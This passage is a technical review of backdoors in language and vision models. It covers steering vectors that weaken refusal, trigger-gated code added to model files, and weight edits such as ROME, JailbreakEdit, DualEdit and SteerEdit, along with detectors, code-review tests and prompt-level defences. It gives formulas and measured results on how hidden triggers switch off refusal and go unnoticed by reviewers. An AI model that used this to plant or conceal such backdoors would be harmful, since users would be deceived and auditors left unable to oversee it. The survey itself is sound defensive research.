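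A user can also reject any vector whose cosine with the direction opposite to refusal is too high. The researchers tested this defence using the lowercase vector for Llama, against an attacker who knows the limit and stays under it. With a limit of 0.10, the attack succeeded on 5.7% of harmful requests, compared with 4.3% for the clean vector and 55% for the unrestricted attack. With a limit of 0.30, it succeeded on about 8%. This is good evidence that the limit works against an attacker who pushes along the direction the defender measures, but the experiment did not cover attacks that use other directions.

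### Harm in directions nobody measured

Removing one direction from Llama 3.1 8B's activations leaves 4,095 dimensions that a steering vector can still change. Joad and colleagues' results showed that some of these also affect refusal.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) applied the same formula to vectors that nobody had tampered with. They steered six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters towards traits such as sycophancy and openness, and measured the effect on the success rate of simple jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around refusal. Some vectors raised the success rate by as much as 57 percentage points, and others lowered it by up to 50. In five of the six models, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how vectors affected one of the jailbreaks.

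Although the cosine was a good warning sign, removing the component along that direction reduced the average size of the change by only about 15% to 25% in those five models. In Qwen 14B, under the same jailbreak, the average fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may rebuild the component that the defence removed.

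The gap between this result and the 82% recovery probably comes from how the vectors were made. Aidakhmetov and colleagues' attack deliberately concentrated the harm along r, where the defence removes it. The untampered vectors were not designed this way, and more of their effect on safety lay in other directions. The two studies also measured different things, because Li and colleagues counted improvements in safety as well as declines. The 82% figure comes from one kind of attack, so it is weak evidence of how well the formula protects against an arbitrary vector.

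Untampered vectors can also do much the same damage as malicious ones. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, used only harmless data to make vectors for answering more readily and for writing in JSON, a common data format. The JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% in Llama 2 7B. But both kinds of steering weakened the models' safety, and attack success rates rose above 80% when the researchers added automated jailbreaks. They think this happens because a vector that favours a direct or structured opening makes the first few words of a refusal less likely. An auditor who finds that a formatting vector weakens refusal has therefore found a real fault, but can't conclude that anyone planted it.

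A vector can be harmful without targeting refusal. Yan and colleagues built an add-on that strengthens refusal, as advertised, but also promotes a brand when someone asks a shopping question. A gate chooses between a refusal vector and a brand vector according to the context. In Llama 3.1 8B, the add-on raised the share of neutral consumer questions whose answers mentioned Coca-Cola, one of six brands in the study, from 27% to 98%. It also raised refusal of harmful requests from 84% to 98%, so it would have passed a safety test with a better score than the unsteered model. A cruder version with only the brand vector lowered refusal in some models, which such a test could have detected.

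Removing the refusal direction would be the wrong remedy because it would strip out much of the advertised benefit and probably leave most of the brand promotion. Yan and colleagues propose suppressing unusual changes to activations while the model runs, which doesn't require knowing the harmful direction. They report that this cut the attack's success rate by 80% in the configuration they tested. To be useful, such a defence would also have to let honest steering through, even though honest steering also changes activations in unusual ways. A tester could find the brand promotion more simply by asking shopping questions with and without the add-on, but a standard safety test doesn't include shopping questions.

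## Trigger-gated steering hidden in a model's code

The altered vectors in Aidakhmetov and colleagues' attack acted on every prompt, and the effect looked selective only because the model normally refuses harmful requests. Someone who also supplies the model's code can add an explicit test for any trigger they choose. Researchers call this an architectural backdoor. The earliest ones made image classifiers fail and did not involve steering.

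### From a checkerboard to any trigger

Until 2022, nearly all known backdoors in neural networks were in the weights, so retraining the network from scratch removed them. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, tested whether the architecture alone could contain one. Their trigger was a small checkerboard in the corner of an image. They added a connection from the input image to a late layer, with a fixed calculation on it. The calculation produced a number large enough to overwhelm the layer's normal output when the image contained a checkerboard, and a number near zero otherwise.

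They tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The backdoored network classified 80.2% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary one. With the checkerboard present, its accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. In another test, they reset all the weights and trained the network to recognise celebrities' faces. Two backdoors stored in weights disappeared, as expected, but the architectural one survived. With the trigger present, the network identified every face as Will Smith.

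The design could disrupt the network but couldn't steer it to a particular answer, so nobody had chosen Will Smith. Its detector also reacted faintly to some clean pictures, so the network could sometimes learn to cancel it during training. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) removed these limits. It built logic gates from simple arithmetic operations that contain no weights. These gates can be combined into any yes-or-no rule, so the detector can recognise any fixed pattern, and retraining can't change it because it has nothing to train.

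All 12 variants had an attack success rate of 100% and did not reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Backdoored and ordinary networks trained from the same random starting point had bit-for-bit identical weights, so comparing weights with a reference model cannot detect this kind of backdoor.

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) extended the idea to large language models, with a different aim. Servers often process several users' requests together, and these backdoors let one user read or control the answers that another receives.

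It isn't clear whether anyone has used an architectural backdoor outside a laboratory. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) reports that a commercial scanner called Guardian examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and raised 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings, some of which concerned structures that look like architectural backdoors. No public analysis has shown that any of these structures responds to a trigger, and the survey treats them as suspicious rather than confirmed.

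### Steering as the payload

Bober-Irizar and Langford's teams changed the label that a classifier gives to a picture. Briglia and colleagues wanted to change how a model behaves, so they made the payload a steering vector:

φ̃(x) = φ(x) + s·T(x)

Here φ(x) is the activation at a chosen layer for input x, s is the steering vector with its strength included, and T(x) is the gate. The steering vector is an ordinary difference of means.

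The formula has the same form as CAST's, but CAST's gate measures the direction of an activation, while T(x) compares each input token's ID number with the trigger's. T(x) is almost exactly 1 for an exact match and otherwise so close to 0 that it should be lost to rounding in the model's arithmetic. A tester therefore won't see the odd refusals on neighbouring topics that CAST's gate can produce.

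An exact match has a disadvantage for the attacker, though, because the gate opens whenever anyone types the token. In their main experiments, Briglia and colleagues used an everyday word as the trigger and refusal as the payload. They inserted the word into questions about pictures and tested two vision-language models (models that take both images and text), Qwen3-VL 8B and LLaVA 1.5 7B. Qwen refused 100% of the triggered questions in both test sets, and LLaVA refused 98.7% in one and 99.8% in the other. Both models were as accurate as before on inputs without the trigger.

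These results are very strong evidence of effectiveness but weaker evidence of stealth. An ordinary test would probably include such a common word, and a refusal to describe a harmless photograph is easy to notice. Some other experiments used a much less conspicuous trigger, a letter from another alphabet that looks identical to a Latin one.

Other payloads worked about as well in the same two models. With the trigger present, the models classified nearly all harmful pictures as harmless and identified more than 99% of other manufacturers' cars as one chosen brand. Results for image generators varied more. On ordinary captions, the share of generated pictures that a second model classified as violent rose from almost zero to 27% in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and to 91% in FLUX.

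The attack was weakest in image retrieval, where the model BLIP ranks pictures by how well they match a caption. The researchers used steering to change the gender of the people in the top results. Steering toward women raised the share of top-ranked pictures showing women from 15.2% to 65.1%, but reduced the share of searches that put the correct picture first from 34.8% to 11.7%. Steering toward men raised the share showing men from 30.8% to 75.9%, and reduced correct first results from 44.8% to 15.6%. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since the correct picture for a caption about a man usually shows a man. But the top pictures also matched the rest of the caption less well, and stronger steering made this much worse. A user might therefore notice the poor search results before noticing the gender bias.

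### What reviewers found in the code

The gate is visible in the model's code, so finding it by inspection depends on whether readers recognise what it does. Langford and colleagues tested this with 11 people from a university computer science department. Ten were students, although Childress and colleagues describe the participants as professional reviewers. The participants first chose between pairs of model files without knowing that some contained backdoors, and they preferred the backdoored file in a third of the relevant comparisons. The researchers then explained the threat and gave them two minutes per file to look for anything suspicious.

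The participants found the backdoor in about 37% of 30 reviews of backdoored files. They also suspected something in 10 of 25 reviews of clean files, or 40%, so suspicion alone was very weak evidence of a backdoor. Success depended heavily on the file. Four of five reviewers found the backdoor in one file, but only one of eight found it in another. In a third file, only one of six reviewers identified the backdoor, even though the code editor displayed a warning about unusual characters. Participants most often suspected a standard passage that downloads weights from a web link. It was harmless there, although such a link could deliver bad weights.

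Briglia and colleagues repeated the exercise with 14 machine-learning practitioners (11 postgraduate students and three from industry). Each received a clean and a backdoored version of the files that define Qwen3-VL and BLIP, and had 15 minutes to compare them and say which they preferred. Eight of the 14 chose the backdoored Qwen file and ten chose the backdoored BLIP file, for reasons such as coding style and apparent extra features. None of them raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them that a backdoor might be present, described roughly how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One participant found the mechanism in the Qwen file, but nobody found the one in the BLIP file.

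Both teams warn against drawing statistical conclusions from so few people. Even if the 14 participants had been a random sample of practitioners, one success in 14 would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 34%. The files, participants and time limits differed between the two studies, so the lower rate in the newer one doesn't show that gated steering is harder to spot than the older backdoors. Still, the newer study shows that competent people can read such code and approve it, so a quick reading can't be relied on as a safeguard.

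The test was also easier than a real audit in some ways and harder in others. Participants received only the relevant files, whereas an auditor might have to search a whole repository and its dependencies. But participants had only five minutes for four files, and an auditor with a trusted copy could use a program to compare the two versions line by line. The added code made up only 1% to 1.5% of each file, so the auditor would have little to read. For a new architecture, there may be no official version to compare against.

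Briglia and colleagues tested only people, but Langford and colleagues also gave their six backdoored files to two chatbots in January 2024. GPT-3.5 found none of the backdoors. Google's Bard found many and generally did better than the human participants, but it also flagged harmless parts and sometimes refused to answer. Both systems are long obsolete, so their results are a poor guide to what a current model would find.

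Bober-Irizar and colleagues concluded that an architectural backdoor needs a path from the input that bypasses the trainable layers, because the attacker can't predict what those layers will do to the trigger after retraining. An auditor can therefore narrow the search by following the raw input through the program and checking every place that uses it, as Langford and colleagues advise. In a language model, the raw input is the list of token numbers. Their main use is to look up each token's starting vector, so an auditor should check why a layer halfway through the model still uses them. The reason may be harmless, since some vision-language models use token numbers to find where the picture belongs in the text.

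Diagrams of the network are less reliable for this purpose. According to Langford and colleagues, one popular drawing tool shows only components with trainable parameters, so it leaves out most architectural backdoors. A list of forbidden operations wouldn't work, because they found 1,067 exact ways to build one basic logic gate with just four operations.

### Following an activation through the layers

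Because reading the code failed so often, Briglia and colleagues also built a detector that monitors the running model. A layer usually changes the residual stream only slightly, so the activations before and after it point in similar directions. The detector detects the sudden change in direction caused by adding a steering vector at one layer.

Suppose a layer normally changes the activation (10, 0) to (10, 1). The cosine similarity between the two is 10/√101, or about 0.995. If the gate opens and adds the vector (0, 6), the result is (10, 7) and the similarity drops to 10/√149, or about 0.82. If the next layer changes this only slightly, to (10, 8), the similarity between its input and output is again nearly 1. The steering remains in the activation, but the similarity drops only at the layer where it was added.

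For each input, the detector records the similarity at every step:

ψ(x) = [cos(φ₀, φ₁), cos(φ₁, φ₂), …, cos(φ_L−1, φ_L)]

In BLIP this gives a list of 12 numbers. For Qwen3-VL, the researchers measured each of 36 steps in three ways (over the whole sequence, for the average token and for the last token), which gives 108 numbers.

The detector then has to decide whether a list is unusual. It uses an isolation forest, a collection of random decision trees fitted only to clean inputs. Each tree picks one of the numbers at random, picks a random cut-off, and divides the examples into those above it and those below. It goes on dividing until the examples are separated. An unusual example tends to end up alone after only a few cuts. In its standard form, the anomaly score is

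a(x) = 2^(−m(x)/c)

where m(x) is the average number of cuts needed to isolate x across all the trees, and c is the number that would be typical for a sample of that size. If c is 10, an input that takes 10 cuts scores 0.5 and one that takes 4 scores about 0.76.

The last step is to set a threshold on clean inputs that were not used to fit the trees. For BLIP, Briglia and colleagues aimed for a false-positive rate of 10%. For Qwen3-VL, they used a stricter procedure, setting the threshold on 500 clean inputs and measuring the false-positive rate on another 500.

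An alert means only that an input produced an unusual path through the layers. To find the cause, the researchers estimated how much each word or token contributed to the score, then removed the top-ranked one and ran the detector again.

| Model and task | Clean inputs flagged | Triggered inputs flagged | Trigger ranked first | Alert cleared by removing or correcting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, retrieval | 9.93% | 92.4% | 94.0% | 87.8% |
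| Qwen3-VL, refusal | 2.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 98.2% |

The ranking results may be the most useful part because they make trigger inversion much easier. The auditor only has to pick the trigger out of a prompt in which the attacker used it. Catching one such prompt could be enough, but, as with a probe, the method can't detect anything until someone uses the trigger.

When the detector is fitted only to clean inputs, the defender also needs no examples of attacks. In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead trained a classifier on labelled normal and abnormal activations. It averaged about 92% accuracy on backdoors. A defender facing an unknown backdoor has no labelled examples of it, and would have to hope that a classifier trained on other backdoors also detects this one.

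### The trigger word in a clean model

In these tests, the program steered the model whenever the input contained the trigger, so the detector might have been reacting to the steering or to the trigger itself. Running the trigger through an unaltered model would separate the two, but Briglia and colleagues report no such run. They measured false positives only on inputs without the trigger.

This matters most for BLIP, where the detector test used the look-alike letter instead of the gender words from the ranking experiment. A foreign letter inside an English word can make the model split the word into rare tokens, which might well produce unusual activations even in a clean model. The detector would then be reacting to the odd spelling, and would also flag some harmless misspellings and foreign names. Removing the word would clear the alert under either explanation, so this doesn't show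 which is right. In Qwen3-VL, the trigger was a common word and the steering was strong enough to make the model refuse every time, so steering more likely caused the alert there.

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, did include this control, though for backdoors made by poisoning the training data. They measured the similarity between successive layers in a clean and a backdoored version of Llama 2 7B, each with and without triggers in the input. The triggers hardly changed the similarity in the clean model but greatly disrupted it in the early and middle layers of the backdoored one. That supports the idea behind the detector, but the values are averages over many inputs, so they don't show how well the signal would separate a single triggered request from an unusual but innocent one.

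Min and colleagues also used the signal to remove backdoors. They fine-tuned models on 100 clean examples with a penalty for abrupt changes between layers, and in one case the attack success rate fell from 65% to 0.5%. They did not test this method on a gate written in code. Fine-tuning doesn't change such a gate or its stored vector, so the method would have to work by training the later layers to counteract the vector.

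Briglia and colleagues expect that an attacker who knows about their detector could weaken the signal it relies on. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports evidence of a similar problem with backdoors made by training. Standard activation-based detectors scored above 94% AUROC on a simple trigger once the model had learned it well. All of them did worse on a model trained to obscure its internal signature, even though the backdoor still worked perfectly. High detection rates against an attacker who wasn't trying to hide from the detector are therefore closer to an upper limit than to an expected value.

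### Ten triggered requests in a million

Even if the rates in the table held up in real use, most alerts would be false. Let p be the share of requests that contain the trigger, d the share of those that the detector flags, and f the false-positive rate. The probability that an alert is genuine is

P(trigger | alert) = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

If a service received a million requests, ten of them triggered, the Qwen3-VL detector (d = 100%, f = 2.6%) would catch all ten but also flag about 26,000 of the others. Only about one alert in 2,600 would be genuine. The BLIP detector's rates would give about 99,000 false alerts and nine genuine ones.

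*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes this problem in computer security. It considers a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. A detector that caught all 20 would still need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson cites studies of industrial control rooms suggesting that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

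For half the alerts to be genuine in the example with ten triggered requests, the false-positive rate would also have to be about 0.001%, or 2,600 times lower than the rate for Qwen3-VL. A stricter threshold would lower the rate, and since the detector flagged every triggered input, its threshold may be able to be somewhat stricter without missing any. But a test on 500 clean inputs couldn't confirm a rate as low as 0.001%. If a detector raises no false alarms on n clean inputs, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false-positive rate is below about 3/n, so demonstrating a rate of 0.001% would take around 300,000 clean inputs.

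The result depends strongly on p. If the trigger were an everyday word that appeared in 1% of requests, 28% of the alerts would be genuine, which is a manageable workload. Ordinary testing would also find such a trigger easily, so an auditor needs the detector most when the trigger is rare, which is when the detector is least precise.

Grouping the alerts by word could make the trigger much easier to find. Suppose that the ten triggered requests all contain the same rare word and that nobody else uses it. The detector flags that word ten times out of ten. If false alerts struck requests at random, the chance that a particular harmless word appearing in ten requests would be flagged every time is 0.026¹⁰, or about one in seven thousand trillion, so the trigger would stand out even among 26,000 false alerts. But false alerts may not be random. Some rare words may always produce unusual activations,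 and these would also be flagged every time they appeared. Testing unusual words in an unaltered model would measure how many such words there are.

An auditor with a shortlist of suspicious words can test them without interpreting activations. The auditor can add each word to a set of harmless questions and run the same weights on them twice, once with the code that came with the model and once with a trusted version of the architecture. If the model refuses only with the supplied code, that code is causing the refusals.

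## Steering converted into a permanent weight edit

Running the same weights with a trusted copy of the code exposes a gate only if the gate is in the code. If an attacker has written both the gate and the steering vector into the weights, the model misbehaves with the trusted code too. The tools for writing them into the weights come from model editing, which researchers developed to correct single facts in a model without retraining it.

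### Editing a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for where a model stores a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 factual statements under three conditions. The first run was normal. In the second, they added noise to the tokens that name the subject, such as "Space Needle", and the probability of the right answer fell by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one activation from the normal run. Restoring a single middle-layer activation at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. MLP blocks had a larger effect there than attention (up to 6.6 points against 1.6), so the researchers chose an MLP block to edit.

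They use a variant of Geva and colleagues' key-value description. Here, a key is the whole list of scores, k, that the block computes for a token, not one row of a matrix. The block's output is Wk, where W is its second weight matrix. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they find the key k* that the model computes for "Space Needle" and an output v* that would make it answer "Paris". They then look for a new matrix Ŵ:

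minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk* = v*

The columns of K are keys from ordinary text, and V contains the outputs the block should keep producing for them. The edit has to store the new fact exactly and should change everything else as little as possible.

The solution adds a rank-one matrix to W, meaning a column vector a multiplied by a row vector u. Its effect on any key is

(a·uᵀ)k = (u·k)a

The block adds the vector a in proportion to u·k, which measures how strongly the current key matches the edited one. This is already a form of gated steering, with both the gate and the vector stored in ordinary weights. In a test on 10,000 facts, a model edited with this method, known as ROME, gave the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% for the unedited model.

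*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, introduced MEMIT, which scales to about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. According to *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026), MEMIT spreads one calculated change over several layers and weighs the old associations against the new ones. Its edits work in only one direction, so an editor who has taught a model that Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple still has to teach it separately that the CEO of Apple is Tim Cook. This doesn't limit backdoors, which only need an association from trigger to payload.

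### From facts to triggers

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to treat a backdoor as a piece of knowledge to insert. A trigger is harder to edit than a subject like the Space Needle because it can appear in any text, and its key changes with the words around it. BadEdit therefore combines keys from several examples. It also adds edits that preserve the correct answers for the same examples without the trigger.

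BadEdit needed 15 examples and two minutes of computing to make GPT-2 XL label every triggered film review as negative, while the model's accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 57.8%. Ordinary training on 67,349 examples achieved nearly the same success rate but took over two hours. It also lowered the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test from 44.5 to 31.6, whereas BadEdit lowered it to 44.3. After fine-tuning on clean reviews, the edit still worked on all triggered reviews in GPT-2 XL and on 89% in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

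These results may not carry over to newer models. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found attacks of this kind much less effective on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. In a news-classification task, the attack succeeded 40% of the time in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and never in a 1-billion-parameter one. Even the 3-billion-parameter model classified only 32% of clean articles correctly, not much better than guessing among four topics, so this was a poor test of stealth.

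They also tested three defences that retrain the model to protect its safety behaviour. Vaccine cut the attack's success rate from 40% to 9.5%, but accuracy on clean articles fell to 13%, and in some other cases it made the attack much stronger. BackdoorAlign was more reliable, though with it some attacks succeeded on the smallest Llama model, where none had succeeded without it.

### Why models went back to refusing

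BadEdit's payloads were mostly fixed outputs, such as a label or the name of a language. Making a chat model answer harmful requests is harder because the payload is a whole reply, and the model's safety training works against it throughout.

The obvious approach is to edit the model so that the trigger produces an agreeable first word, such as "Sure". Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025) tried this with ROME on Llama 2 7B in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful prompts, the attack succeeded only 37% of the time. The edit could make the model say "Sure", but often no harmful answer followed. "Sure" was the most likely first word, but typical openings of a refusal ranked close behind.

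Chen and colleagues' own method, JailbreakEdit, targets several phrases of acceptance at once. This raised the success rate on the same prompts to 64% with four phrases and 71% with sixteen. On another set of prompts, the four-phrase version did slightly worse than ROME (61% against 67%). Chen and colleagues also saw their own edited models begin to comply and then refuse within the same reply. They attribute this to the model giving too little attention to the trigger.

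Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DualEdit*, named the problem "safety fallback" and measured it token by token. In models edited with earlier methods, refusal words became likely again between roughly the 10th and 27th tokens of the reply. This makes sense because the model computes every new token from all the text so far, including the harmful request. The edit makes one opening more likely but leaves the safety training largely intact, and the influence of a single "Sure" fades as the reply gets longer.

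DualEdit makes agreeable words more likely and refusal words less likely in the same edit. On the Do-Not-Answer prompts, it succeeded 88% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 59% to 66% for the four earlier methods. Jiang and colleagues also report a lower fallback rate, which they define as the share of replies that open agreeably but then refuse. It was 30% with DualEdit, compared with 45% to 59% for the earlier methods. These rates are probably too high because the measure probably counts outright refusals as well. It gave 94% for the unedited model, which had no reason to open agreeably.

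The edit also lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score on an ordinary test of difficult school science questions from 90.7% to 83.5%. An auditor with the original model could measure a drop of that size, but many harmless modifications would cause one too.

### Editing in a direction instead of a word

At ACL 2026, Yin and colleagues presented SteerEdit, which targets a compliance direction z rather than particular words. This direction is essentially Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction reversed. If the trigger makes the activations for a harmful request resemble those for a harmless one, the model should be less likely to go back to refusing later in the reply.

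To confine this shift to the trigger, SteerEdit looks for a weight change Δ that meets two conditions:

ΔK₀ = 0

ΔK = αZ

The columns of K₀ are keys from clean inputs, the columns of K are keys for the trigger in different contexts, and every column of Z is the same vector z. As before, α sets the strength. The first condition requires the edit to add nothing to the block's output for clean inputs, and the second requires it to add αz when the trigger appears. The clean inputs include harmful prompts without the trigger, so that the edit doesn't weaken refusal in general.

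The set of directions that satisfy a condition like the first one is called a null space. *AlphaEdit*, a 2024 model-editing method that Jiang and colleagues cite, had already used a null space to protect existing facts.

A toy example with keys of three numbers shows how the conditions work. Suppose the sampled clean keys are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the trigger's key is (1, 1, 2). Neither clean key uses the third coordinate, so the edit can act on it freely. Let the edit write z multiplied by half the third coordinate:

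Δk = ½k₃·z

| Input | Key | What the edit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled clean input | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Sampled clean input | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| Trigger | (1, 1, 2) | z |
| Clean input outside the sample | (1, 0, 0.2) | 0.1z |

Both conditions hold exactly, with α = 1. They also protect any clean input whose key is a combination of the sampled keys, such as (3, −1, 0). The last input in the table is also clean, but it receives a tenth of the shift because its key extends slightly in a direction the sample didn't cover. Two samples can't cover three dimensions, so that direction may look unused mainly because the sample is small.

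The same thing happens with real keys, which have thousands of entries. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on a finite sample and may weaken if real inputs differ from it. The guarantee is approximate even for the sampled inputs, because clean keys have small components in many directions and the method treats the smallest as zero. The researchers also collected keys only at the last token of each prompt, although the edited layers process every token.

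A leak of 0.1z will usually be too small to change a refusal into an answer, but the leak can be larger if the trigger's key resembles clean keys. If the trigger's key in the example were (1, 1, 0.1), the edit would have to multiply the third coordinate by 10 to deliver z, and the clean input (1, 0, 0.2) would then receive 2z, twice as much as the trigger. This may help explain one of Yin and colleagues' failed variants, in which the trigger was an everyday English word. The edited model answered 65.9% of harmful requests with the trigger and 61.3% without it, so the trigger made little difference.

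### Results on four sets of harmful prompts

SteerEdit was much more selective with a less common trigger. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B answered before and after the edit.

| Prompts | Unedited, no trigger | Unedited, trigger | Edited, no trigger | Edited, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 1.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 53.5 |
| Misuse | 19.7 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 52.8 |
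| Do-Not-Answer | 17.8 | 21.9 | 25.4 | 68.8 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 33.1 | 35.4 | 32.1 | 83.3 |

Running the unedited model with the trigger is a useful control, and it shows that the trigger has little effect by itself. Briglia and colleagues' detector test lacked a control of this kind.

StrongREJECT shows the edit's effect most clearly because the unedited model refused nearly all of its requests. The 83.3% on Do-Anything-Now overstates the effect, since the model already answered about a third of those requests and the edit added 48 points. Yin and colleagues also told the language model grading the replies to choose the higher score in unclear cases, which may have raised all the figures.

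The edit also changed the model's behaviour without the trigger. On Do-Not-Answer, the share of requests it answered with no trigger present rose from 17.8% to 25.4%. With 343 prompts, chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large. An auditor comparing the original and edited models could notice the increase, but it would look like the mild loss of safety that ordinary fine-tuning often causes.

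The first condition accounts for nearly all of the stealth. When Yin and colleagues dropped it, success on StrongREJECT rose to 65.5% with the trigger, but the model also answered 63.7% of the requests without it. Its scores on three tests of general ability fell to an average of 61% of their original level, compared with 98.6% for the full method. Removing the refusal direction from the weights altogether, as Arditi and colleagues had done, gave success rates of 85.8% with the trigger and 82.0% without it.

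The comparison with JailbreakEdit suggests that targeting a direction reduced fallback. The fallback rate is the share of replies with an agreeable opening minus the share that the grader counted as successful attacks. On StrongREJECT, it was 2.8% for SteerEdit and 29.2% for JailbreakEdit. Adding the success rates back shows that about 56% of replies opened agreeably under each method. Nearly all of those openings led to harmful answers with SteerEdit, compared with fewer than half with JailbreakEdit.

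JailbreakEdit was also far easier to notice than SteerEdit. In AlpacaEval, where a language model compares two systems' answers to ordinary requests, Llama 3 8B's win rate fell from 33.2% to 10.5% after JailbreakEdit, but only to 32.1% after SteerEdit. Chen and colleagues had based their claim of stealth mainly on how the edited model handled harmful prompts without the trigger. That test wouldn't reveal this loss of quality.

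### Defences that work on the prompt

Yin and colleagues tested three defences on the edited Llama 3 8B. ONION uses a separate language model to find and delete words that make the input read much less naturally. BEAT adds a known harmful question to the input and checks whether the model's response to that question changes, since a trigger that switches off refusal also makes the model more likely to answer it. Self-Reminder adds an instruction telling the model to answer responsibly.

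| Edited with | No defence | ONION | BEAT | Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakEdit | 26.7 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| DualEdit | 37.2 | 11.8 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| SteerEdit | 53.5 | 14.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |

These are the percentages of StrongREJECT requests that the model answered when the trigger was present. SteerEdit had the highest success rate under every defence because it started from a higher rate. Each defence removed roughly 70% to 80% of the successful attacks, whichever edit had produced them, so these results don't show that SteerEdit resists defences better.

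The remaining risk is still serious. Even with BEAT, the edited model complied with 10.6% of the requests, compared with 1.0% for the unedited model. An attacker can also retry, and if attempts were independent, ten requests would have a 67% chance of producing at least one harmful answer. But repeated attempts would also help a defender who groups the blocked prompts by word.

Yin and colleagues criticise Self-Reminder for making models refuse harmless requests. It did so with JailbreakEdit, where refusals of safe questions that look dangerous rose from 22.8% to 40.0%. With SteerEdit, they rose only from 1.2% to 4.8%, close to the unedited model's 4.0%.

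All three defences work on prompts, and none examines the weights or activations. ONION depends on the trigger looking out of place. BEAT doesn't, but it detects only payloads that affect refusal. Neither would help an auditor decide whether to install a model, because both work only when someone uses the trigger.

### What the weights and activations should show

Yin and colleagues did not test any method that inspects the weights or activations. We can therefore only infer what such a method would find from the formulas, though these are quite informative.

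If someone passes the edited file off as an official release, comparing hashes is enough to show that it has changed. Subtracting the original weights should then show how. Because every column of Z is the same vector, the edit in each layer can only write along that layer's z:

Δ = z·uᵀ, so Δk = (u·k)z

In the toy example, u is (0, 0, ½). An auditor who subtracts the original matrix from the edited one should find a difference of rank one, apart from rounding, and should find no difference in matrices the attacker left alone. Editing a few single neurons would instead change only a few rows or columns.

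A rank-one difference doesn't prove an attack, because a legitimate correction made with ROME also leaves one. LoRA, a popular, lightweight form of fine-tuning, also produces low-rank changes, though usually of a higher rank. The auditor can get stronger evidence by computing the refusal direction from the original model and comparing it with z. If z points in nearly the opposite direction, the edit would weaken refusal whenever u·k is large and positive, which few legitimate edits would do.

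An auditor may be able to use the vector u to find the trigger. It works like the condition vector in CAST, so the auditor can use it to score texts. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, which is few enough for the auditor to try each one in several ordinary sentences. Because the backdoor has to work in many contexts, a single-token trigger should score highly in most of these sentences. A longer trigger would be harder to find this way.

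If the model has also had ordinary fine-tuning, its difference from the original will include those changes too, making the edit harder to isolate. If the original is unavailable, the auditor has to look for signs of editing in the suspect weights alone. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, did this for factual edits. They made hundreds of example edits and trained the rest of the model to name the inserted answer from the edited matrix, without seeing the question. This worked for 96% of ROME edits in Llama 3 8B and 91% in Qwen2.5 7B.

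Removing the strongest components of the edited matrix, which the inserted fact is thought to dominate, also undid many edits. This restored the original answer in up to 95% of cases in GPT-2 XL, but only 80% in Llama 3 and 63% in Qwen. The same components helped to distinguish edited matrices from unedited ones, though the difference was smaller in Llama 3 than in an older model.

This is good evidence that direct edits leave traces in the weights, but weaker evidence that the same tools would detect SteerEdit, because Youssef and colleagues did not test backdoors. SteerEdit also has no single answer to recover, and its formula penalises large changes, so the edit may not be among a matrix's strongest components.

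An auditor could also compare activations by running the same prompt through the original and edited models. The outputs of the first edited block should differ by (u·k)z, which should be large at the trigger and small elsewhere. Even the small differences on ordinary text would lie along z, so they could reveal what the edit does before anyone finds the trigger. In practice, an auditor with both models can usually subtract the weights, which is simpler.

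Chen and colleagues provide some indirect support for this approach. They plotted Llama 2 7B's activations on triggered prompts. The activations of the model edited with JailbreakEdit were clearly separate from the clean model's, while those of models edited with ROME and MEMIT were closer to them. This evidence is only suggestive, because the plotting method, t-SNE, reduces thousands of dimensions to two and can distort distances.

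To an auditor without the original model, a triggered prompt could look safer than it is. SteerEdit moves the activations for a harmful request towards those for harmless ones, so a probe that measures harmfulness along this direction might classify the request as harmless. Briglia and colleagues' detector might also work poorly, because SteerEdit spreads its shift over several layers. A better clue might be that a separate classifier labels a request's text harmful while the model's activations resemble those for a harmless request. An ordinary jailbreak could produce the same mismatch, so the auditor would still have to check whether the same words work on a clean model.

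## Backdoors written into a few unused neurons

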